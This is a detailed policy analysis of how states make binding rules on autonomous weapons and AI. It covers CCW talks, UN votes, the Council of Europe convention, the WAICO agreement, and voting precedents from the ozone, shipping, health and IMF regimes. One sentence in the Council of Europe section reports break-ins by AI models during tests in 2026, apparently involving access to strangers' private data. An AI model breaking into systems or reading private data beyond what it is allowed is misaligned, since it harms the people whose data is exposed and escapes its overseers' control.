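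A mandate to "elaborate" can produce a treaty, although campaigners treated the loss of "negotiate" as the main defeat. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted one five years later. That mandate, however, specified a convention as the goal. The CCW decision does not, and because it omits "prohibitions and restrictions", the instrument need not forbid anything.

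The mandate goes further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). She acknowledged that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

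A party that wants no binding rules will have several more chances to stop them. It can object to the wording of the instrument, to the group's recommendation on its legal nature, and to adoption in 2028. Even if it objects to none of these, it can decline to ratify the protocol. The group will next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027, and again from 30 August to 3 September.

### Four years of votes in New York

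States have also voted on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly every year since 2023. The draft resolutions start in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

| First Committee vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
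| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Support has barely changed, but the resolutions have become more demanding. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The second set up consultations in New York, held in May 2025. The third urged the CCW parties to finish their elements with a view to future negotiations, and the text of 29 October 2026 called on them to proceed to negotiation. The United States voted for the first two and against the others. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained in 2026. The plenary adopted the first three resolutions by similar majorities and normally votes on such texts in December.

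At least 39 of the 163 states that voted yes are not CCW parties and have no vote in the convention's decisions, because the CCW has 128 parties and four of them voted no. North Korea, the fifth opponent, is not a party and has no veto in Geneva. The five opponents had only 3% of the votes cast in New York, but any of the four that are parties could have blocked the same request in Geneva.

The resolution asks the CCW to act and does not propose a conference elsewhere. Some of the 163 would probably refuse to support one. South Africa wants a clear mandate to negotiate, but it warned the preparatory meeting that moving the talks would deepen divisions. South Korea and India also argued against splitting the work between forums.

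### Four treaties that left a consensus forum

States can take a blocked negotiation elsewhere. They can call their own conference and choose its rules, or use the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a treaty text and open it for signature.

Antipersonnel mines were the first modern test for the CCW. In May 1996 its parties tightened the protocol on mines but did not ban them. That October, at a meeting in Ottawa, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in December 1997 to sign a ban. The negotiating conference, in Oslo, could adopt articles by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, among other changes, but won too little support and withdrew its proposals. The conference then adopted the text without a vote.

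Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many of them unexploded. After the CCW review conference of November 2006 failed to agree on negotiations, Norway invited willing states to Oslo. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin. The United States, Russia and other users of cluster munitions then pushed for a weaker CCW protocol that would have permitted newer types. In November 2011 about 50 states, most of them committed to the ban, used the consensus rule to block the protocol and protect the stronger treaty, as parties to an existing rule can in the five-state model.

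The negotiators of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, prepared in advance for consensus to fail. In 2009 the United States had made consensus a condition of its support, and a first conference failed in July 2012. When the General Assembly called a second one, it kept the consensus rule but asked the conference president to report back as soon as the talks ended. On 28 March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text. Mexico suggested adopting it anyway because the UN had no definition of consensus, an argument close to the one that had prevailed at Cancún, but Russia objected. Kenya then announced that a group of states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, would take the text to the Assembly. The Assembly adopted the treaty five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, including Russia, China and India.

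The nuclear ban treaty went furthest in proceeding without the states that have the weapons it prohibits. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a consensus body of 65 states, has not produced a treaty since the mid-1990s. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to call a conference under the Assembly's own voting rules. The nuclear-armed states stayed away. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, cast the vote against.

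| Treaty | How states adopted the text | In force | Parties, roughly | Major producers outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Without a vote in Oslo; 122 states signed that December | 1999 | 160 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Without a vote in Dublin, by 107 states | 2010 | 110 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Brazil |
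| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | General Assembly, 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions | 2014 | More than 110 | United States (signed, not ratified), Russia, India |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | UN conference, 122 to 1, with 1 abstention | 2021 | More than 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

### Whether the absent states changed their conduct

The mine treaty has the best record. Parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than 50 countries once produced antipersonnel mines, and the campaign's yearly Landmine Monitor now lists about a dozen that produce them or reserve the right to. The legal trade has almost stopped. The United States never joined, but it has used almost no antipersonnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and in 2014 it pledged not to use them outside Korea.

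The treaty was not the only reason for this restraint. The United States had suspended mine exports in 1992, five years before the ban, partly in response to the same campaign. American restraint also proved reversible. President Trump lifted the limits on use in 2020, President Biden restored them in 2022, and in 2024 Biden decided to send mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty.

Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. In response, five of its neighbours, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. They had accepted the ban for years, but came to think they might need mines. Their governments argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that their most likely attacker still used.

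Cluster munitions followed a similar course. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing the difficulty of getting sales approved in the political climate. The United States had not joined the convention banning them, so this is fairly good evidence that the stigma had an effect even in a country outside the treaty. But Russia has used cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine, Ukraine has used them too, and the United States began supplying Ukraine from its own stocks in July 2023. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025.

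China, a major arms exporter, abstained from the 2013 vote that adopted the Arms Trade Treaty but joined in 2020. The United States, which sells about two-fifths of the world's major arms exports, signed in 2013 but told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to become a party. The treaty's effect is hard to see even among its parties. Britain and France kept supplying Saudi Arabia with arms during its war in Yemen. An English court ruled in 2019 that ministers had licensed such sales without properly assessing past violations of humanitarian law, and the government resumed licensing a year later.

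The nuclear ban treaty has not changed the arsenal of any nuclear-armed state. The United States, Britain and France said on the day it was adopted that they did not intend ever to join. Some banks and pension funds cite the treaty when they refuse to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons, but those companies have still had enough orders.

Across the four cases, states that stayed out of a treaty changed their behavior most when the weapon mattered least to them. Mines and cluster munitions were useful but replaceable for a rich army that was not defending its own border. Governments that considered a weapon essential, whether nuclear missiles or minefields facing an enemy, ignored the treaty or left it.

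### Whether autonomous weapons should follow

Supporters of leaving the CCW have twelve years of evidence that the consensus rule favours delay. They also have a text, a large majority and several governments willing to lead, which is most of what they need for a conference elsewhere. Løvold concluded after the November conference that states serious about protecting people would now have to pursue rules elsewhere. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thought the outcome raised doubts about whether the present negotiating framework is viable.

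A treaty among willing states could include the two bans that the expert group could not agree on. Parties could forbid production, export and investment in their own territory, which would affect companies that buy components or raise money across borders. The treaty could also give allied armies a common standard, which some non-parties might follow to make joint operations easier.

The case against leaving is that Russia and the United States would almost certainly not join the resulting treaty, and Israel, India and China probably would not either. Japan's government argued in 2024 that rules need the participation of states with advanced technology to be effective. According to 日本時事新聞, a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'. Five European states left the mine treaty over the same problem, and some of them may well refuse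 a similar obligation for weapons that are already shaping the war in Ukraine.

Stigma may also work less well against autonomous weapons than it did against mines. Investigators can identify a mine's maker from its remains, but two drones of the same model can attack with or without a human decision, and the difference may exist only in software settings and deleted logs. Anews notes that public information often does not show how much a human was involved in a particular attack. A government accused of breaking the ban could claim that an operator had approved the strike, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. A treaty that required states to keep records of each attack would help, but only for states that joined it.

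These arguments are better reasons to keep expectations of a separate treaty modest than to avoid writing one. The CCW is not restraining Russia or the United States either, and a protocol they accept by 2028 will probably require little beyond existing law. The Geneva talks are worth continuing mainly if they produce operational commitments that the large military powers will follow, such as tests before deployment or limits on the area and duration of an attack. The American statement in September praised the work on human control and asked for more of it, which suggests that a modest result of this kind is possible, though the Russian statement was less encouraging.

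The threat to leave the consensus forum is therefore weaker than it was for arms exports. The United States wanted an arms trade treaty in 2013 and helped take it to the General Assembly. It opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons, and a ban adopted by other states would have little direct effect on it. Russia calls talks in other forums "counterproductive", which suggests that it would rather keep the subject where it has a veto, but this mild dislike is probably not enough to make it accept prohibitions.

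In September, Panama raised another option under the convention. Article 8 lets a majority of the parties have the UN, as the treaty's depositary, call a conference on a new protocol at any time. A majority of the 128 parties is 65, and 66 had declared themselves ready to negotiate by August, so they could open formal negotiations without Russia's permission. Finishing them would be harder, because the conference must adopt a protocol "in the same manner" as the original convention, which governments adopted by consensus. However, the objectors would then have to block a finished treaty in public, rather than object to a word in a negotiating mandate.

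If states move negotiations to the General Assembly in New York, the treaty's conditions for entering into force will matter as much as the vote. In 1996 India blocked a ban on nuclear tests in the Conference on Disarmament, and Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including India, ratify it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. The mine ban treaty required ratification by any 40 states and entered into force 15 months after it opened for signature.

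Supporters of a binding treaty can wait until 2028 to choose between the two forums. The General Assembly could leave the work in Geneva and ask for a report as soon as the mandate ends, as it did for the arms trade in 2012. If one or two parties then blocked a text that most of the others accepted, the Assembly could vote on it within days. Delegations that now oppose moving the talks, such as South Africa's, would find this easier to support than an immediate move, and the expert group would know during its next 20 days of meetings that a text might be adopted despite an objection.

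## Two treaties on AI and their decision rules

States have signed two treaties devoted to AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024. Twenty-nine states signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The convention contains legal duties, but its parties have not yet settled how their joint body will make decisions. WAICO's agreement has a fairly detailed voting rule but gives its members little power over one another.

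### Who negotiated the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe began preparing a text in 2019, and its Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the treaty from 2022 to 2024. The 46 member states had votes on the committee. The EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and several other non-members took part without votes. China, India and Russia were absent. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia a few weeks before the committee first met.

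The European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), a Global Public Policy Institute study that relies heavily on interviews. The Commission, which spoke for all 27 EU states, slowed the process until they gave it a negotiating mandate in November 2022, because the EU was still writing its own AI Act and did not want the two texts to conflict. Serious bargaining began in spring 2023.

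The member states could have outvoted an objector, since their Committee of Ministers can adopt a treaty text by a two-thirds majority. Instead they worked towards a consensus that in practice included the United States, which had no vote. American influence came from the value of an American signature, which a majority could not compel even if it adopted stricter wording. A country's signature gives it similar influence when a summit host circulates a draft declaration.

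Many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, also put wide participation ahead of an ambitious text. They gave up little at home by doing so, because the AI Act would apply inside the EU whatever the convention contained.

The 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry had much less influence. They could speak in plenary sessions, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text and gave them little time to comment on its drafts. Officials said that excluding them made the talks faster and franker, and that negotiating positions had been leaking. Campaigners still won some changes, including a duty to assess how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

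Companies such as Meta, Microsoft and IBM also took part but said little, because they saw early on that the treaty would not regulate them directly. Their attendance fell noticeably after the committee published a draft in July 2023, which is better evidence of how they expected the treaty to affect them than anything they said about it.

### The compromise on private companies

The longest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The Commission wanted its duties to apply to companies unless a party opted out. The United States, with support from Canada, Japan and the UK, wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a party opted in to covering companies. American negotiators argued that they could not promise more, because Congress had passed no general AI law and President Biden's executive order applied mostly to federal agencies.

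Article 3 of the Council of Europe (2024) convention requires every party to apply the whole convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must address AI risks in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose, but it can choose whether to apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may change the declaration at any time.

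Hoxtell treats the result as a win for the opt-in side. The result is slightly stricter than a pure opt-in, because a party that ignored the risks from companies altogether would be in breach, but it would be hard to show that a particular measure was not "appropriate".

One party to the convention could pass a law giving people the right to challenge a company's automated hiring decisions while another published voluntary guidelines for employers, and both could claim to comply. The convention forbids reservations, apart from one designed for federal states, but letting parties choose how they regulate companies has much of the effect of a reservation.

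In the five-state model, a common rule adopted by consensus could not go higher than 20. A clause like Article 3 lets each state choose its own strength instead, so the reluctant state can apply 10 and the most willing can apply 90. No state has a reason to block such a text, but no state has to do more about companies than it would have done anyway, except declare its choice and report on it.

Civil society groups opposed the compromise, arguing that most risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law come from how private companies design and use AI. They were probably right about the effect on frontier developers. The clause covers a developer that runs a benefits system for a government, because the developer is then acting on a public authority's behalf. When the same developer sells the same model to the public, its duties depend on what its home state and the states where it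 sells have chosen.

### National security and research

The Commission and the United States swapped positions on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, partly to keep out governments such as China's, which it expected to refuse any limits on their security services. The Commission wanted an exemption because EU governments consider national security their own responsibility and had given the Commission no mandate to negotiate on it.

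| Issue | What the Commission wanted | What the United States wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Covered, with an opt-out | Not covered, with an opt-in | Each party chooses how to address them |
| National security | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |

The exemption frees a party from applying the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the "understanding" that these activities respect international law, including human rights law. Campaigners obtained the wording on international law, but it adds no new duty because that law already applies to these activities. The treaty does not cover national defence.

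Another article still reflects the American aim of keeping certain states out. Any state that helped to negotiate the convention may sign it, but other states can join only after it enters into force, and only if they are invited with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. A single party could therefore keep China out. Hoxtell describes the treaty as open to every state, which is true in the sense that no state is ineligible.

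The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 happened during tests, and reading a stranger's private data would arguably fall under that exception. The convention would normally not cover a training run that stays inside a company's own data centre, however capable the model.

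### Ratifications and the monitoring body

In autumn 2026 the convention had 21 signatures, but only the EU had ratified it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of which must come from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member.

The EU signed on behalf of its 27 states, so the three required ratifications by members will probably have to come from the other 19. By September 2025 eleven of these had signed: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the UK. If three of them and one more signatory ratified in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. Few ratifications are needed, and the delay so far suggests that few governments consider the matter urgent.

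Once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties will oversee it. Parties must report to the conference within two years of joining, and their reports must cover both public authorities and private companies. The conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, consider amendments and help to settle disputes. It cannot penalise anyone, and a dispute about the treaty can go to court only if the parties involved agree on one.

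The convention leaves the conference's voting rule to the parties, who must write the rules of procedure and adopt them by consensus. A party that dislikes majority voting can therefore keep it out of the rules. Hoxtell expects the first states that ratify to settle how demanding the reports will be. A high standard would make the convention more effective but could put off governments that are still deciding whether to join.

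Amending the convention is harder still. The Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment, and every party must accept it before it takes effect. Any one party could therefore block the addition of the testing rule for large models, but the parties that want it could write a separate protocol among themselves.

### The agreement that founded WAICO

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed WAICO in July 2025. The 29 states that signed its agreement a year later included Russia, Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The Business Times' *Waico* notes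 that none of the original 29 belongs to the G7 or the EU.

According to an article-by-article analysis by Magliveras, a professor of public international law, the agreement limits the organisation to civilian AI. It creates two organs, a Council of all members that takes the decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council meets in plenary session every year and elects a chairperson, with attention to geographical balance.

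A plenary session needs a quorum of two-thirds of all members. The Council decides by consensus, but if it has not reached one "after every effort has been exhausted", a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough. The agreement does not define when every effort has been exhausted. The chairperson will probably decide that, subject to rules of procedure that the Council has yet to write, so the chairperson's role could matter as much as it did at the end of the Cancún climate conference.

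With 29 members, the quorum is 20. If only 20 members attend and all vote, 14 votes carry a decision, fewer than half of the membership. Magliveras gives 13, but 13 out of 20 is 65%, just short of two-thirds. Abstentions could lower the number further if the Council followed the UN practice of not counting them. If eight of the 20 abstained, eight of the remaining 12 votes would be enough.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if every member votes | Votes that block a decision if every member votes |
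|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

China and Lesotho each have one vote. China can prevent consensus, but if all 29 members then voted, it would need the support of nine other members to block a decision. Ten members could also stop the Council from deciding anything by staying away, since the remaining 19 would be too few for a quorum.

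The first row of the table matters because the agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, so the organisation could start work with three members. Magliveras worries that a single vote could then decide a matter. With two members present, a two-thirds majority would normally require both votes, but one would be enough if the other member abstained. His broader concern is sound, because three states could adopt the rules of procedure and the first budget, and states that ratified later would inherit both.

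### Whether Council decisions bind members

The Council's decisions bind members on the organisation's own affairs. It admits new members, adopts the financial regulations, and sets annual contributions, which members owe even when outvoted on the budget.

The Council's authority over AI policy looks much weaker. Under the agreement, the organisation is to match supply with demand among members, help them build capacity, encourage open-source development and cooperate with other bodies. It is also to "align and coordinate" national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. These tasks call for persuasion and organisation, and none of the articles Magliveras describes obliges members to put a Council decision on AI into national law.

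Magliveras suggests that WAICO could produce "hard law" in the form of legally binding principles and guidelines, without a new treaty. But an international organisation has only the powers its members gave it, and a general task of coordination is a weak basis for legislation. If 14 members adopted the testing rule over the objections of six, the six could reasonably argue that they had joined a body for cooperation and never agreed to let it regulate their developers. It is safer to read such a decision as a recommendation, unless the members accepted it separately.

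This also helps to explain why China was willing to propose an organisation in which others can outvote it. The Council can decide how to spend WAICO's money or which projects to run, and China may occasionally lose such a vote, but that would not change what a Chinese company may do in China. In the convention, which does create domestic duties, states insisted on consensus or unanimity at nearly every later step.

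### Money and withdrawal

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale that the Council sets, based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. That system has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay.

WAICO can also take money from governments, international organisations, companies and private individuals, and it can earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve each outside contribution, and contributions may not distort the organisation's purposes. A technology company could therefore help to fund the body that coordinates its members' technical standards, and Council approval will be a safeguard only to the extent that the Council is willing to refuse money. Contributors get no extra votes, but a host government that paid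 for much of WAICO's work would have other kinds of influence over that work.

A member of the Shanghai organization can leave with at least a year's written notice, but must still pay what it owes for its time as a member. A state that lost an important vote there could therefore withdraw before the decision had much effect. A party to the Council of Europe convention can leave faster, about three months after giving notice.

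### Whether the WAICO agreement is in force

The agreement was probably not yet in force by early December 2026. It requires three ratifications, and no state other than China and Russia appears to have announced one. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November in a one-sentence decision, and Russia's government accepted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November.

However, *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), on the Russian business news site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November as the date the agreement itself takes effect. The report names no third state, and 26 November is also the date of the Russian decree, so it may have mistaken the decree's date for the agreement's. A third government could also have ratified without publicity.

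The number of members is unclear for a similar reason. On 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry, quoted by the business outlet Yicai, said that 38 countries had become founding members. These countries are signatories, and most have not yet consented to be bound. The ministry also said the organisation was still in preparation. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows standard-setting in China, found that the organisation had not yet settled its leadership.

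### Comparing the two treaties

WAICO has the stronger decision rule because its Council can vote if talks fail, and no member has a veto. The convention's parties have no equivalent vote, and any one of them can block the rules of procedure, an amendment or the admission of a state that did not take part in the negotiations.

The convention imposes stronger obligations than WAICO, whose members mainly promise to cooperate and pay. A party to the convention must give people seriously affected by AI systems a way to obtain information and complain, set up independent oversight, and assess risks before harm occurs. These duties are broad but legally binding, so a government that ignored them would be in breach even if no one could penalise it. National judges can also draw on them when they apply existing human rights law.

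The convention's negotiators wanted the parties to take on duties at home, so they gave each party control over any later change. WAICO's founders could accept majority voting more easily because the majority would have little say over national law. Georgia signed both treaties and can easily keep its promises under both.

The two states that matter most for compute have each signed one of the treaties. The United States signed the convention under President Biden, and China has ratified the WAICO agreement. Missing signatures are therefore a smaller part of the problem than they were with most summit declarations.

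Hoxtell reports that American ratification is highly unlikely under President Trump. Even if the United States ratified, it could declare that it was addressing private companies through "other appropriate measures" and point to its voluntary framework for testing advanced models. American developers would have new duties mainly when they worked for public authorities, except on work that protected national security. The EU's ratification has more practical effect on companies that sell in Europe, but the AI Act imposes those duties on them anyway.

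Chinese developers are in a similar position. Their government regulates them under its own laws, and the WAICO agreement adds no duty to test or disclose a model. The organisation could still influence companies through its members' purchasing. If members agreed on a technical standard and bought only systems that met it, a developer that wanted those contracts would have to comply, wherever it was based. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities and asks whether they would in practice adopt Chinese-led standards.

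## Rules that let a majority bind a minority, and why powerful states resist them

Neither of the two AI treaties lets its members impose new duties on one another by vote. Several older treaties do, and they still respect the principle that only a state's own consent can bind it. A government that ratifies one of them accepts its procedure for changing the rules, and so consents in advance to any stricter duty the procedure later produces.

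### Adjustments under the ozone treaty

The 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* limits the production and use of these substances. Under Article 2(9), the parties can tighten the limits at a regular meeting through what the treaty calls an adjustment. They must first make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the change, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries with special status under the treaty and a majority of the other parties. The adjustment binds every party, normally six months after the depositary circulates it. A party that voted no can avoid it only by leaving the protocol.

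Suppose 110 of these developing countries and 40 other parties vote. The developing countries could supply the 100 votes needed for a two-thirds majority by themselves, but they would still need votes from 21 of the other 40 parties.

The original protocol required a 50% cut in CFCs, the main group of chemicals it covered. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries, without any parliament having to ratify the change. The parties have never needed to vote, though the possibility of a vote may have made consensus easier to reach.

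The double majority replaced a rule that resembles some ideas for AI. Until the change that UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) records, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave a few industrial countries a joint veto. They gave up the veto at a meeting that also created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, so both groups had reason to accept the new rule.

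Adjustments can change only the treatment of chemicals already on the protocol's lists. To add a new chemical, the parties must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty with the same rules could let a majority lower the compute threshold for testing, but extending the treaty to robots, for example, would require an amendment that states would have to ratify.

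American courts have been wary of decisions by treaty bodies. An environmental group argued that the US environmental regulator, the EPA, had ignored conditions the parties had set for exempting a pesticide, methyl bromide. The D.C. Circuit (2006), a federal appeals court, held that the parties' decisions, which set guidelines at one meeting and approved exemptions at another, were not "law" that the EPA had to follow. Treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions about who may legislate, according to a case note, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017). The ruling did not concern adjustments, which the protocol expressly calls binding, and Congress had already told the EPA to speed up its phase-out if the parties sped up theirs. An AI treaty with an adjustment clause would probably need a similar instruction from Congress to work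 smoothly in the United States.

### Silence as consent in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted tacit acceptance because governments were slow to accept treaty amendments. Its early treaties usually required two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment before it entered into force. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of the amendments adopted to the 1960 safety convention between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances. Under tacit acceptance, which the newer conventions use, an amendment enters into force on a set date unless enough parties object. This generally takes 18 to 24 months.

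Under Article 16 of the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), known as MARPOL, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt an amendment to the technical annexes and set a deadline for objections at least ten months away. The amendment fails if, by then, objections come from at least one-third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months after the deadline. In 2016, for example, IMO members adopted rules on recording ships' fuel consumption that would count as accepted on 1 September 2017 unless enough parties objected.

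A single party can also exempt itself by declaring that it does not accept the amendment. Under Article 16, it then counts as a non-party for that amendment, but another article requires parties to give the ships of non-parties no more favourable treatment than those of parties. A ship whose flag state has opted out can therefore still be held to the rule in the ports of states that accepted it.

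MARPOL also allows explicit acceptance. When the parties adopt an amendment, they can require acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, together accounting for half of the world's tonnage. This choice determined the outcome for the IMO's Net-Zero Framework, which would have charged ships for excess greenhouse gas emissions.

In April 2025 states approved the draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16, well over two-thirds of the votes cast, though many states abstained, according to Professional Mariner's *IMO delays adoption of Net-Zero Framework for one year*. Before the adoption meeting in October, the United States threatened supporters with tariffs and sanctions. At the meeting, opponents proposed explicit acceptance, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by BIMCO, a shipowners' association. This would have replaced tacit acceptance,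 under which opponents had to persuade enough parties to object, with a rule that required supporters to persuade enough parties to accept. A large flag state could then have helped to block the framework by doing nothing.

The states never voted on that proposal. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 29 states abstaining or absent, according to King & Spalding's *Impacts of Postponed IMO Vote on Global Carbon Pricing Rules on Shipping*. A simple majority on a procedural motion was enough to stop a text that needed two-thirds to pass. The IMO announced that the session would resume a year later and that members would work towards consensus in the meantime (IMO, 2025).

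It did not resume. In early December 2026 the committee instead approved the outline of a weaker package, although most parties still supported the original, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The weaker rules would enter into force in 2029 at the earliest. The IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification, according to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026).

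An environmental observer listed the United States, Saudi Arabia, Argentina, Panama and Liberia among the opponents of the Net-Zero Framework, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026). Panama and Liberia register roughly 30% of the world's tonnage, so they would need allies with another 20% to block an amendment. The American fleet is about 1% of world tonnage, which gives the United States almost no blocking power under MARPOL, and it relied on its power over trade instead. Tacit acceptance has worked for half a century on technical changes that few governments opposed, and the Net-Zero Framework was its first test against a determined great power.

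### Opting out at the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) can make binding regulations on five subjects, including quarantine and the safety of medicines in international trade. Under Articles 21 and 22 of its constitution, the assembly of all members can adopt a regulation by simple majority, and the regulation binds every member that does not reject it or enter a reservation by a deadline. A minority can therefore opt out but cannot block the regulation for other members.

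In June 2024 the World Health Assembly adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations, its rules on disease outbreaks. The United States, which was already leaving the World Health Organization, rejected them in July 2025. They entered into force that September for the states that had not objected.

An opt-out rule helps bind governments that would accept a duty but might take years to ratify it, though it cannot bind a government that has decided to refuse. Applied to the testing rule, it would probably bind dozens of states quickly, but few that are home to a frontier developer.

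### Votes in proportion to money

Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have votes roughly in proportion to their financial quotas, which reflect the size of their economies, plus an equal, small number of basic votes. An amendment to the IMF's founding agreement needs approval from three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the total votes. Most amendments then bind every member, including those that rejected them. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes and is the only country that can block an amendment alone.

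The United States has delayed IMF reform without voting against it. In 2010 members agreed to shift votes towards emerging economies, but the change needed American acceptance, and Congress did not approve it until December 2015.

Forethought's notes describe a closer precedent for AI in Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964. The United States could have built a satellite system by itself but wanted the legitimacy of an international one. Under the interim rules, important decisions needed the American votes plus 12.5% from other members, or 8.5% if the members had not decided within 60 days. These rules gave the United States a veto and its partners a modest check on American decisions, which is perhaps the most that a country with a large technical lead will offer.

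### The Security Council as lawmaker

The Security Council can make rules for every UN member in a single day. After the attacks of September 2001, resolution 1373 required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Resolution 1540 of April 2004 required them to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. Neither duty had an end date or was tied to a particular conflict, so both closely resembled legislation. No parliament had to consent, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter these duties prevail over obligations under other treaties.

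In the debate on resolution 1540, India objected that treaty-making belongs to all states and that the Security Council was taking it over. The resolution has also been weaker in practice than its form suggests. Its committee collects national reports and arranges assistance but cannot impose penalties, and many governments took years to pass the required laws.

The Council could adopt the testing rule if it found that untested models threatened international peace. It could impose the rule, without their agreement, on the 188 states that have no veto, but either the United States or China could veto it.

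### The same rules with compute in place of ships or money

The table below shows who could block a change if a treaty on frontier AI copied one of these rules and weighted states by compute. It uses the UN panel's figures of 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else.

| Rule | United States (75%) | China (15%) | If the United States is not a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty before 1990: yes votes must represent half of the parties' compute | Blocks alone | Cannot block alone | China has 60% of the parties' compute and blocks alone |
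| Ozone treaty now, with the home states of frontier developers as one group | Blocks alone if only it and China are in the group | The same | China is the whole group and blocks alone |
| MARPOL, tacit acceptance: objectors with half of the world's compute can block | Blocks alone by objecting | Cannot block alone, but can opt out | Nobody can block by compute |
| MARPOL, explicit acceptance: parties with half of the world's compute must accept | Blocks alone by doing nothing | Cannot block alone | No amendment can enter into force |
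| WHO opt-out | Exempts itself | Exempts itself | It has no duty |
| IMF-style voting with an 85% quota | Blocks alone | Just short of a veto | China has 60% of the votes and blocks alone |
| Security Council | Veto | Veto | Does not arise |

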